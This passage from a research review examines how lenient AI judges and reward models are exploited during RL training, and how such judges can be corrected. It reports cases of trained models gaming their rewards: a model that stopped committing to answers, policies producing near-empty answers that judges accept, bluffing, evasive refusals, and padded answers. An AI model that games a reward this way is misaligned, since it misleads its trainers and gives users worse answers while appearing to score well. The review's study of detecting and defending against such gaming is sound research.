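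### A legal model that stopped answering

The most dramatic loss of commitment comes from an experiment without an AI judge. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted three surface features: citations, legal jargon and length. A simple program computed the score without checking whether the response was correct or even gave an answer.

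After training, the share of responses to 320 test questions that ended with the required "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" fell from 90.0 to 10.9 per cent, and overall accuracy fell from 50.0 to 7.2 per cent. In one example, the original model correctly answered a question about a consumer contract in two words, while the trained model restated the contract's clause for 203 words and never answered.

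Sahoo and Shenk prove that a policy which never commits is optimal under this reward. The proof assumes that a response can be equally long and full of jargon whether or not it gives an answer, so a long response ending in "Yes" scores just as well. The policy therefore had nothing to gain by answering, but the proof doesn't show why a policy that used to answer would stop.

The likely reason is that responses were limited to 256 tokens (words and word fragments), and the instructions put the answer on the last line. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, which is more than would fit. Average length rose from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half, so many responses must have hit the limit before reaching the answer line.

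Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or was cut off by the length limit. Rerunning the trained model with a higher limit would settle this. The few answers it did give don't help distinguish the two explanations. About 35 of the 320 responses contained an answer, and 65.7 per cent of those were right, compared with 55.6 per cent before training. On a smaller test set, only one of five answers was right.

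Even if the model did learn to avoid answering, no judge in the experiment mistook an evasive response for a good one. The experiment shows that a model can stop committing to answers when its reward doesn't depend on whether it commits. An AI judge that gave evasive answers full credit would also make reward independent of commitment, but real judges usually reward right answers as well.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

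A judge may have dozens of flaws, and a policy can exploit only those it stumbles on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple rule for predicting which flaw comes first. For each kind of bad answer, multiply how often the untrained policy writes it by how often the judge accepts it:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{answers per step} \times \text{share of that kind} \times \text{acceptance rate}$$

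Exposure is the expected number of times per training step that the policy is rewarded for a given kind of answer. Even if the judge would reward a certain kind of bad answer every time, this flaw is harmless, at least at first, if the policy never produces such answers.

They tested the rule with 14 kinds of near-empty answer. These contain no mathematics, but some judges accept them as correct solutions to mathematics problems, even though most of the judges could compare them with a reference solution. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote such answers by itself only 19 times in 174,760 responses. To make them more common, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, replacing some with near-empty ones so that each kind made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples.

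In 12 of the 36 main training runs, which used seven judges, the policy took up at least one kind of near-empty answer. The first kind it took up was always the one with the highest exposure. It was also the kind the judge accepted most often in six of those 12 runs, and the kind the policy wrote most often in two. The highest exposure also correctly predicted which kind the policy would take up in six further runs. In these, the researchers had planted only two kinds, at 3 to 3.8 per cent in total, and either frequency or acceptance alone would have predicted the wrong one.

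Planting is not always necessary. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which supplied one of the 14 kinds, began with a training run that accidentally collapsed into near-empty answers that a 72-billion-parameter judge kept rewarding.

Hard questions were essential for the policy to learn to exploit the judge. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their questions. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard questions but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard questions and nearly two-thirds of answers to easy ones. Under GRPO, an accepted near-empty answer therefore received an advantage about 2.6 times as large on the hard set as on the easy set. This fits the earlier argument that vagueness becomes worthwhile on the questions a model is least likely to get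 right.

### An illustration for vagueness

Nobody has tested the exposure rule on vague answers, but made-up numbers show how it would apply. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per training step, as in those experiments. If 10 per cent are vague and the judge credits 30 per cent of the vague ones, the exposure is

$$256 \times 0.10 \times 0.30 \approx 7.7$$

rewarded vague answers per step. In the main runs, the lowest exposure at which the policy took up a near-empty answer was 1.92, and it had collected 234 to 804 rewards for that kind of answer beforehand. At 7.7 per step, a policy would reach those totals in about 30 to 105 steps. These thresholds come from one small model on mathematics problems, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

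A model also seems to learn vagueness more readily than near-empty answers, because ordinary models already give underspecified answers. Suppose that 5 per cent of a policy's answers were underspecified and 50 per cent named the wrong person or thing. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo passed 66 per cent of underspecified answers and 1.7 per cent of those with wrong names. At those rates, the policy would receive nearly four times as many rewards for underspecified answers as for wrong names.

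Even with high exposure, training increases vagueness only if the judge credits vague answers more often than the average answer in the group. If it credits 30 per cent of vague answers, vagueness grows on questions where it passes 20 per cent of all answers and shrinks on questions where it passes 60 per cent. Averaging across questions could hide these changes.

The exposure rule predicts only which flaw takes over first. In several runs, another kind of near-empty answer later replaced it, usually one that the judge accepted more often. Once the first kind fills most of each group, the average score approaches its acceptance rate, so only a kind that the judge accepts more often can become more common. If vagueness behaves the same way, a policy might begin with the vague phrases it already uses and then drift towards those the judge credits most reliably.

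### Whether any policy has become vaguer

No training run appears to have shown a policy becoming vaguer because an AI judge credited vague answers. Several runs partly fit this description, but they mostly show other bad habits.

Models trained against a lenient judge can learn to give wrong answers that look right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school mathematics using verdicts from a judge that had no reference answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent while true accuracy stayed at 20 per cent. The wrong answers also got past other judges, and a panel from three model families accepted 55 per cent of them. These answers were plausible and definite, as one would expect when every question asks for a number.

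Models also learn to bluff. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know" for half a point. General leniency makes guessing more attractive, and with a lenient judge the models learned to answer nearly everything. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when trained with the answer key.

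Some policies have become evasive. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that policies trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to decline requests and still received high marks. The judges credited a failure to answer, though an open refusal isn't vague. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) mentions a milder case. A policy trained to imitate conversation learned to offer several possible replies at once and to ask needless clarifying questions, both of which put off committing to anything. The paper lists these habits among other tricks that worked on its small judge, but doesn't say how common they were.

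Models can also pick up hedging from an AI judge's preferences, as LLaVA did from GPT-4V's, but a hedged answer still makes its claim.

The nearest case to learned vagueness is Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write long factual answers, with a reward from an automated grader that used a language model to split each answer into claims and check them against web searches. If $F$ of an answer's $T$ claims had support, the basic reward was

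$$\frac{F}{T+1}$$

Chen and colleagues' published comparison of rewards doesn't support their statement that rewarding precision alone led the model to write much shorter and less detailed answers. With the basic reward, the average number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, and precision rose from 45.0 to 69.7 per cent. The 1 in the reward's denominator may have discouraged very short answers, since an answer with a single true claim scores only 0.5. Their description better fits an earlier stage of training, where supported claims fell to 17.5 when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten answers to each question. That stage also taught the model to reason before answering, which may have contributed to the fall.

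When the researchers added a small bonus for the number of supported claims, precision rose to 74.5 per cent and supported claims to 38.3, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 36.9 per cent of the time. They found that the model had padded its answers with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. An early version, asked who Leon Wildes was, said that he was an immigration attorney and that further details weren't readily available, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

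That answer is clearly evasive, and an automated grader rewarded it. The grader correctly judged the claims to be true. The fault was in the score, which gave general and specific claims equal value, as do measures of factual accuracy that count only errors. The paper also does not measure how general the statements were or how many answers contained them.

If a policy did learn to be vague, there is some reason to think it would also be vague on new questions. Yue and Vance found that rewarded wrong answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge credited its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The form of an answer carried over much more readily. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Vagueness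 is more like a form than a fact, because a phrase such as "in the early part of the century" can answer thousands of different questions.

The same study shows that a judge can also be too strict. When a strict judge rejected 11 of Llama's 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, the model refused to name 98 per cent of the other such capitals that it had known. It still knew most of them, because it named 94 per cent of those it had refused when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

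The gap in the evidence exists partly because many training experiments use tasks with numerical or very short answers, which leave little room for vagueness, and partly because researchers haven't looked. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a judge and measured how long the policy took to exploit it. They tried bonuses for particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight runs, starting anywhere between step 68 and step 478, and generally sooner if the rewarded feature had tended to accompany good answers early on. The same design could test a bonus for vagueness, but it would show only how quickly a policy starts exploiting such a bias, not whether real judges have it.

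Researchers could test whether a real judge's leniency makes a model vaguer by training two copies of the model on the same open-ended questions. The first copy would get the judge's ordinary scores. The second would also get the judge's scores, except on vague answers, which careful graders would score instead. The length limit would need to be high enough for responses to finish, and people who didn't know which copy had written each response would rate how specific it was. If only the first copy became vaguer, the judge's extra credit for vague answers would be the cause.

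## Changing the grading rules and correcting the judge

The easiest remedy is to give the judge written rules for grading unclear answers. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. Their judge grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They describe the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as it can and doesn't attempt those it isn't confident about.

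Their grading prompt, which several later papers reuse, handles hedging and vagueness separately. Hedging doesn't change the grade. In the copy printed in *SealQA* (2025), an answer that names both of Barack Obama's daughters counts as correct even if it adds "I'm not sure and would have to double check". In the copy in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a wrong statement is still incorrect if it begins "it is possible that". *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) summarises the scheme as grading a response "not attempted" if it doesn't fully give the reference answer but doesn't contradict it either. A vague answer to the Westphalia question, such as "in the seventeenth century", would therefore get the same grade as "I don't know".

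Small changes in the grading prompt's wording can change that answer's grade. The judge in *Cortex* (2026) must choose "not attempted" for anything "too vague to make a factual claim" and "incorrect" for anything incomplete. The century is incomplete but makes a factual claim, so "incorrect" fits the prompt better. However, the paper's description puts insufficiently specific answers under "not attempted". In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), an answer is correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the right one. The researchers presumably meant answers that contain the right one along with other material, but a century also covers a year.

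Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) used the most generous rule, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They were grading chatty replies, in which the fact might come after several sentences of sympathy, so they told GPT-4o to mark a reply correct if any part of it agreed with the right answer. It could mark a reply incorrect only if the reply agreed with a listed wrong answer or directly contradicted the right one. An evasive reply does neither, so a judge has little ground for marking it incorrect. For example, when asked whether Denver's airport hides a secret headquarters, one of their warm models called the idea "a fascinating, though intriguingly speculative topic" and encouraged the user to keep exploring.

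The table applies the wording of each rule to the Westphalia replies. A real judge might not follow the wording this closely.

| Reply | SimpleQA's rule | "Too vague" rule | "Covers" rule | "Any part" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably 1648" | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| "probably 1659" | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| "in the seventeenth century" | not attempted | incorrect or not attempted | arguably correct | correct |
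| "historians discuss several dates" | not attempted | not attempted | incorrect | correct by default |
| "I don't know" | not attempted | not attempted | not attempted | correct by default |

The last cell is odd. Before the analysis, Ibrahim and colleagues filtered out refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", but their list doesn't include "I don't know".

They also checked the judge, GPT-4o, against two human graders on 235 replies, and it agreed with them 90 and 86 per cent of the time. Because the graders used the same criteria, this agreement shows that GPT-4o applied the rule much as a person would, but not whether the rule gives evasive replies too much credit. If $h$ comes from people following a generous rule, $g - h$ can be close to zero however generous the rule is.

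A third grade also changes nothing by itself, because someone still has to turn the grades into a score. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* uses an F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among those attempted. It simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{correct}}{2 \times \text{correct} + 2 \times \text{incorrect} + \text{not attempted}}$$

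An error therefore adds twice as much to the denominator as a vague answer. One extra guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is above $F/2$. A model with an F-score of 0.4 can expect to gain by guessing if it is more than 20 per cent sure. The score thus gives vagueness no credit but still encourages a lot of bluffing.

The question prompt can also discourage responses that would receive the third grade. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the benchmark to 1,000 cleaner questions and revised the grading prompt. When the research group Epoch AI runs that benchmark, it keeps the three grades but tells the model that there is "no penalty for being wrong" and asks for its single best guess (Epoch AI, *SimpleQA Verified*). This is a sensible way to measure how much a model knows, but it doesn't test well whether the model admits when it doesn't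 know an answer.

### Not stated means not met

For longer answers graded against a rubric, the equivalent rule is "not stated means not met". The judge credits a criterion only if the answer contains what the criterion asks for, and it may not fill gaps with what the writer probably meant. If the criterion is "gives the year 1648", an answer that says only "the peace that ended the Thirty Years' War" fails, even though a reader could look up the date from that description.

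The rule rightly targets charitable readings, which accounted for 39 per cent of the wrong credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs. It would do less about the 33 per cent in which an answer met only half of a two-part criterion. Splitting such criteria in two would work better for those.

This rule is also unfair to concise writers who leave out a step that any expert would supply. In the Thai bar exam case, a judge following it would side with the harshest of the three examiners on any criterion that asks for the missing citation. The rule is unfair, too, to writers who say the right thing in unexpected words. A judge that only looks for "1648" will miss that "two years before 1650" states the year, so the instruction should be to credit whatever the text logically implies.

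The rule can also hurt readers. If silence on any point loses marks, a model in training will probably learn to mention every point that might be on the rubric, and models trained on rubrics already write much longer answers. The rule does the most harm when the judge can't recognise errors. Suppose a model knows six of ten required facts. It scores 60 per cent if it gives those six and admits that it doesn't know the rest, but 90 per cent if it invents the other four and the judge catches only one.

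If the judge recorded one of three outcomes for each criterion (met, contradicted or not stated), the score could penalize a false statement more than a missing one. Recording only "met" or "not met" doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Telling the judge to be strict

A developer might tell the judge to be strict instead of writing a rule about unclear answers. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) show in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* how badly this can go. They had language models grade code, worth 35 points, that 570 students had written for a university computer vision exam. Two people had graded every submission, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. Each model's error was the average distance between its totals and the mean of the two human totals.

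The ordinary prompt called the model "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The strict version called it harsh and told it to award the lowest defensible score for any work that was incomplete, buggy or off the rubric, and never to give "partial credit if the task does not run correctly". With the strict version, 14 of 17 open models had errors of at least 8 points. Three models gave almost no points. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave an average of 0.00 out of 35, and GLM-4-9B gave 0.56.

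The harsh tone had little effect. Mistral-Small's error was still about 25 points when the researchers replaced "harsh" with "fair" but kept the two instructions. On three models that they tested more closely, calling the grader harsh without the two instructions changed the error by less than two points. The ban on partial credit alone made two of the three stop grading.

That ban contradicted the rubric, which assigned partial credit, and some models seem to have followed both. In two runs that the researchers annotated by hand, 20 and 43 per cent of the submissions with a score of zero had a written explanation listing the partial credit the student had earned. As with the judge that passed an answer it had identified as off the subject, the mistake came in converting a sound reading into a score. But Habibullah and colleagues do not claim that conflicting instructions fully explain the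 collapse. Removing the rubric's breakdown of marks should have eased the conflict, but it made the collapse worse.

Commercial models handled the strict prompt much better, and none of them stopped grading. The prompt raised GPT-5.5's error from 2.43 to 4.43, Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1.86 to only 2.75.

On a second exam, in machine learning, the same strict prompt made ten of the open models worse and seven better. The exam was worth about 65 points and was taken by 1,038 students. Under the ordinary prompt, 15 of the 17 models marked it too generously, and the strict prompt offset some of that generosity. The most generous models tended to improve most, with a correlation of −0.73 between a model's original bias and the change in its error. A lenient prompt could also help or hurt by accident. It cut GPT-5.4's error on the vision exam from 4.69 to 2.69,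 because that model had been marking too low, but raised its error on the machine learning exam from 4.30 to 8.30.

So a strictness prompt shifts all the scores, and whether that helps depends on where they started. The students were writing code, so none of this tests vague answers. But there is no reason to expect that a general instruction to withhold credit would single out unclear answers. If it lowers both $g$ for vague answers and the credit for good ones by 20 points, the judge becomes harsher but no better at telling them apart.

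Training reduced grading errors more than prompting did. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open models on about 3,900 examples of human marks from the two exams. On students the models hadn't seen, errors fell to between 1.75 and 2.01 points on the vision exam and between 3.29 and 3.53 on the other. On both exams, these errors were smaller than the gap between the two human graders. After fine-tuning, harsh prompts changed the errors by no more than 0.32 points, whereas before it they had raised one model's error from 4.06 to 23.81.

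Judges respond to both the content of a rule and its phrasing. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked four small commercial models whether an AI agent's actions complied with a written safety policy. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one, for instance from "any violation" to "clear and significant violations", changed 32 to 71 per cent of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. But rewordings that three annotators had certified as equivalent also changed up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts, beyond the changes seen when rerunning an identical prompt. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy had the largest effect for three of the four judges. For a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, rewording the policy changed no more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt. When adding a rule about vague answers, it therefore helps to test several phrasings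 before attributing a change in scores to the rule itself.

### Retraining on vague copies

A reward model has no grading instructions to rewrite, so Bharadwaj and colleagues changed its training data. Their method, counterfactual data augmentation, adds examples in which the vague answer loses.

1. Take a pair of answers from the original preference data and check whether either one is vague.
2. If neither is, have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to make it vague.
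3. Add a new pair in which the original preferred answer beats the vague rewrite.
4. Mix the new pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies, and fine-tune the reward model on the mixture.

They did the same for the other four features they studied. The reward models' miscalibration (their disagreement with the human majority) changed as follows.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
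|---|---|
| vagueness | −22.8 |
| jargon | −17.1 |
| length | −3.4 |
| sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) | +3.8, from 40.6 to 44.4 |
| list formatting | +4.7, from 12.6 to 17.3 |

Vagueness improved the most, but the reward models had started out disagreeing with people on more than half of the pairs and still disagreed on about three in ten. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two rises to overcorrection. The reward models had chosen flattering answers less often than people did and lists about as often, so training against those features pushed them too far. It therefore makes sense to measure $g - h$ before applying this training, since a bias of zero or less needs no correction.

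The result for vagueness is encouraging, but the test was easy. GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both training and testing, from similar instructions, so the reward models may have learned to recognise the kind of vague overview that GPT-4o writes. Those overviews were also broader than the specific answers, so a reward model that had only learned to give broad answers lower scores would have improved too.

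The added pairs also leave out cases where the vague answer should win. Suppose the original data preferred "1648" to "1659". The rewrite turns "1659" into "in the seventeenth century", and the reward model correctly learns to prefer "1648" to the vague answer. But no added pair compares the vague answer with "1659". Since vague answers lose in every added pair, the reward model could learn that they always lose, and a policy trained against it would then score higher by inventing a year. Adding pairs in which a true vague answer beats a specific false one would guard against this.

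### Removing a hedging direction

Fein and colleagues tried to correct the opposite bias, a penalty for hedging, without retraining the reward model. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes the score from them. If hedging shifts those numbers in a consistent direction, subtracting that direction should stop hedging from affecting the score.

To find the direction, they ran the reward model on plain and hedged versions of the same answers. They averaged the final-layer activations for each kind, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. Call that direction $\mathbf{p}$. For any new answer with activations $\mathbf{h}$, they replaced $\mathbf{h}$ with

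$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Here $\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$ measures how far the activations point in the hedging direction, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that to remove, with $\alpha = 1$ removing all of it. For example, in two dimensions with $\alpha = 1$, if $\mathbf{p} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\mathbf{h} = (2, 1)$, then $\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h} = 2$ and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = (0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $\mathbf{p}$. After full removal, two answers whose activations differ only along $\mathbf{p}$ get the same score.

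The table compares the reward models before and after, averaged over the same four sets of questions as in the earlier results.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | Hedged right beats plain wrong | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 9.4 → −3.6 | 40% → 49% | 34% → 46% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 28% → 60% | 5% → 60% |
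| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 53% → 74% | 13% → 64% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 52% → 75% | 26% → 70% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 46% → 72% | 5% → 60% |

The penalty almost vanished, and average accuracy on RewardBench2, a newer general test, stayed at 70.1 per cent. The reward models' scores for hedging also began to depend on whether they had ranked the question correctly, a more sensible pattern that the direction had apparently been masking. Before the change, Skywork-Llama-8B nearly always scored the plain version of a right answer higher than the hedged one. Afterwards it did so 65 per cent of the time on questions it had ranked correctly and 39 per cent of the time on the others.

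Removing more of a direction isn't always better. In their related test, Fein and colleagues removed the directions for the confidence labels and measured the correlation between preferred label and correctness. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, it rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with $\alpha = 1$ but fell to 0.01 with $\alpha = 1.5$. For Skywork-Llama-8B, full removal cut it from 0.35 to 0.13. They also warn that correcting a single feature can redirect a bias instead of removing it.

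This method may or may not work for vagueness. It did poorly on sycophancy, where it couldn't stop reward models from agreeing with users' wrong suggestions without also making them agree less with right ones. A "vagueness direction" could also easily reflect how informative the answer is. The method requires access to a model's activations, which rules out most commercial judges.

### Several judges and a few human labels

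A panel of judges might catch mistakes that a single judge lets through. *Beyond Consensus* tested this by using its fourteen judges of programming feedback to estimate what share of each model's comments were valid, on the six sets of comments that human experts had labelled. The worst single judge was off by as much as 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote was off by up to 14.8 points, largely because about 10 per cent of verdicts were missing or unreadable. After the researchers repaired most of those verdicts, the largest error fell to 4.8 points.

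A minority veto did better. It rejects a comment if at least four of the fourteen judges call it invalid, and its largest error was 2.8 points. The researchers chose the threshold of four because it worked best on these six sets, so the error on new data could be larger.

The veto achieved this while catching only 30.9 per cent of invalid comments, compared with 19.2 per cent for a majority vote. It also rejected 4.5 per cent of valid ones. About 92.5 per cent of comments were valid, so out of 1,000 the veto would wrongly reject about 42 and wrongly pass about 52. These errors nearly cancel, so the estimated share of valid comments is 93.5 per cent, only a point too high. Despite this accuracy, the veto would work very badly as a reward, because more than two-thirds of the invalid comments would still earn full credit. No voting rule could fix this completely, because about a quarter of the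 invalid comments got past all fourteen judges.

The second method in *Beyond Consensus* accepts that the judges are biased and estimates by how much. Let $a$ be the true share of acceptable answers, TPR the share of good answers a judge passes, and TNR the share of bad answers it fails. The judge's pass rate should then be

$$P = a \times \text{TPR} + (1 - a)(1 - \text{TNR})$$

Fourteen judges grading fourteen models give 196 pass rates, which depend on 42 unknowns: one $a$ for each model, and a TPR and TNR for each judge. A regression fits the unknowns to the pass rates, with a penalty for straying from any available human labels. Errors in TNR get the heaviest weight, ten times that of errors in TPR, because the judges' main weakness is failing to catch bad answers.

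Without human labels, the method performed very poorly, with a maximum error of 15.8 points, because the best fit to lenient pass rates comes from treating them as accurate. With one labelled set, it matched the best panel. With five, the error on the remaining set averaged 1.2 points across the six ways of choosing which set to leave out. Some of the individual errors were probably larger, and the average isn't quite comparable with the veto's 2.8, which is the worst of six.

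### Correcting a pass rate

With one judge and a labelled sample, no regression is needed. Rearranging the equation above gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$a = \frac{P + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge passes 80 per cent of a model's answers. On a sample that people have labelled, it passed 96 per cent of the good answers and failed 60 per cent of the bad ones. Then

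$$a = \frac{0.80 + 0.60 - 1}{0.96 + 0.60 - 1} = \frac{0.40}{0.56} \approx 0.71$$

The true share of good answers is about 71 per cent, nine points below the pass rate. Out of 1,000 answers, 714 would be good and 286 bad. The judge would pass 686 of the good ones and 114 of the bad ones, a total of 800, which matches the 80 per cent pass rate.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the TNR. If people had labelled only 50 bad answers, a TNR of 0.60 would be uncertain by about 14 points either way, and the corrected share by about 7. The estimate is even less reliable when the judge passes most bad answers. With a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, the denominator is only 0.21, so an error of one point in the observed pass rate becomes an error of nearly five points in the corrected share.

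The correction fixes average scores but not individual rewards. Applied to one verdict at a time, it turns every pass into 1.07 and every fail into −0.71, so a vague answer that the judge wrongly passed gets the same 1.07 as a correct one. GRPO rescales scores within each group, so a policy trained with it would learn the same thing from the corrected verdicts as from the raw ones.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, which *Beyond Consensus* itself calls "a strong assumption". Training will very likely break it. A TNR is an average over different kinds of bad answer, and GPT-4 Turbo was far better at catching wrong names than underspecified answers. In the made-up example below, the judge rejects 80 per cent of plainly wrong answers but only 20 per cent of vague ones that deserve no credit, and training then makes the policy's answers vaguer.

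| | When people labelled the sample | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad answers that are vague | one third | four fifths |
| Actual TNR | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Actual share of good answers | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Judge's pass rate | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Corrected pass rate, using the old TNR | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The policy has got worse by 11 points, but the corrected figure has gone up by 9. Someone who had adjusted for the judge's leniency would still conclude that training was working. Estimating separate error rates for vague and plainly wrong answers would help if there were a reliable way to sort new answers into those two kinds. Otherwise, the only protection is to label fresh samples as the policy changes, with enough examples of the kinds of answers it now writes.

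### The risk of punishing honest uncertainty

The main objection to these changes is that a harsher judge may penalise models for expressing doubt. This is a serious concern because many judges and reward models already mark hedged answers down. In a made-up example, a model has a 50 per cent chance of being right. The original judge credits 95 per cent of plain right answers, 90 per cent of hedged right answers and 50 per cent of vague answers, and it never credits a wrong answer. A harsh prompt lowers those rates to 90, 60 and 20 per cent. A narrower instruction, which denies credit only to vague answers, leaves the first two rates unchanged.

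| Judge | Average score for a plain answer | For a hedged answer | For a vague answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| told to be harsh | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| told to deny credit to vague answers | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Both changes remove the incentive to be vague. But the harsh prompt also makes a confident guess score much better on average than a hedged answer, so the model would learn to state a 50/50 guess as fact. That is arguably worse than vagueness, which a reader can at least recognize.

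The objection therefore applies strongly to telling a judge to be strict in general, but much less to giving it a rule about content. Under SimpleQA's prompt, a hedged right answer can get full credit while a vague one gets none. Habibullah and colleagues advise never telling a grader to withhold credit, out of concern for students who attempted the work in good faith, but the instruction they tested banned partial credit that the rubric required. A rule that assigns a grade to vague answers need not contradict the rubric. Such a rule can still be badly worded. In *Cortex*, the description of the "not attempted" grade includes uncertainty as well as refusals and insufficiently specific answers, so a judge that took it literally could give that grade to "probably 1648".

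Even a well-written rule would treat some honest models unfairly. If a model knows only the century, "in the seventeenth century" is the most informative true answer it can give, yet SimpleQA's scheme gives that answer no more credit than "I don't know". Partial credit based on how far an answer narrows things down, as in Ellinger and Groh's scale, would be fairer to that model. But a model that knows the year could earn the same partial credit while withholding the year, so partial credit has to stay well below the credit for the exact answer. The rule also needs to protect an open "I don't know". If the question states a penalty for errors, as under the confidence-target rule, a model has a reason to say it doesn't know instead of guessing.

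A test of both effects at once is missing. Thakur and colleagues tried a prompt with an explicit rule against underspecified answers but didn't report its effect on hedged ones, and the studies of hedging didn't vary the rule on vagueness. Running the same judge with and without such a rule, on both vague answers and correct but hedged ones, would show how much the rule penalizes honest uncertainty.

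## Sending uncertain cases to people

The remedies described so far have the judge grade every answer, including those it can't grade reliably. Under selective judging, it grades an answer only when it is confident enough and escalates the rest to a stronger judge or a person. Coverage is the share of cases that the automated judges settle. If they settle 9,200 of 10,000 answers, coverage is 92 per cent and the other 800 go to people.

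### A threshold with a guarantee

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) worked out how to set the confidence threshold for a judge that compares two answers, so that the verdicts it does give agree with people at a chosen rate. They found that obvious measures of confidence, such as the probability a judge gives to its own verdict, overestimate how often people will agree.

Their alternative is to have the judge imitate several annotators. Each prompt shows it a different handful of past comparisons with human verdicts, and then asks about the new pair. If $p_j(y)$ is the probability of verdict $y$ under the $j$th of $N$ prompts, the judge's confidence is

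$$c = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j(y)$$

Suppose five simulated annotators give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The judge averages these and picks A with a confidence of only 0.6. For GPT-4, this method roughly halved the gap between confidence and actual agreement.

The threshold comes from a sample of about 500 pairs that people have already judged.

1. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs above it.
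2. From that count, calculate an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement, one that would be too low at most 10 per cent of the time.
3. Lower the threshold step by step while the bound stays within the permitted rate, and keep the last threshold that passes.

If the permitted rate is 20 per cent, 30 disagreements in 200 pairs would pass because the bound is about 19 per cent. At a lower threshold, 48 disagreements in 250 pairs would fail because the bound is about 23 per cent, even though the observed rate is 19.2 per cent.

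The system tries a cheap judge first, then stronger ones, and abstains if none is confident enough. The table shows its coverage.

| Task | Target agreement with people | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies | 80% | 79.1% |
| Chatbot replies | 85% | 63.2% |
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% |

GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78 per cent of the chatbot comparisons when it had to judge all of them. The selective system met the target of 85 per cent agreement in 91 per cent of repeated trials on random splits of the data. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its stated probability exceeded 0.85 met the target in only 0.1 per cent of trials.

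The guarantee covers the average over many cases, so it doesn't apply to any one candidate's script, as *SoK* points out about exam grading. The method also assumes that disagreement with people becomes rarer as confidence rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* notes that this assumption can fail and proposes training a separate confidence estimator. In Jung and colleagues' study, people supplied the labels but didn't review the cases on which the system abstained.

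### Looking things up and asking a stronger judge

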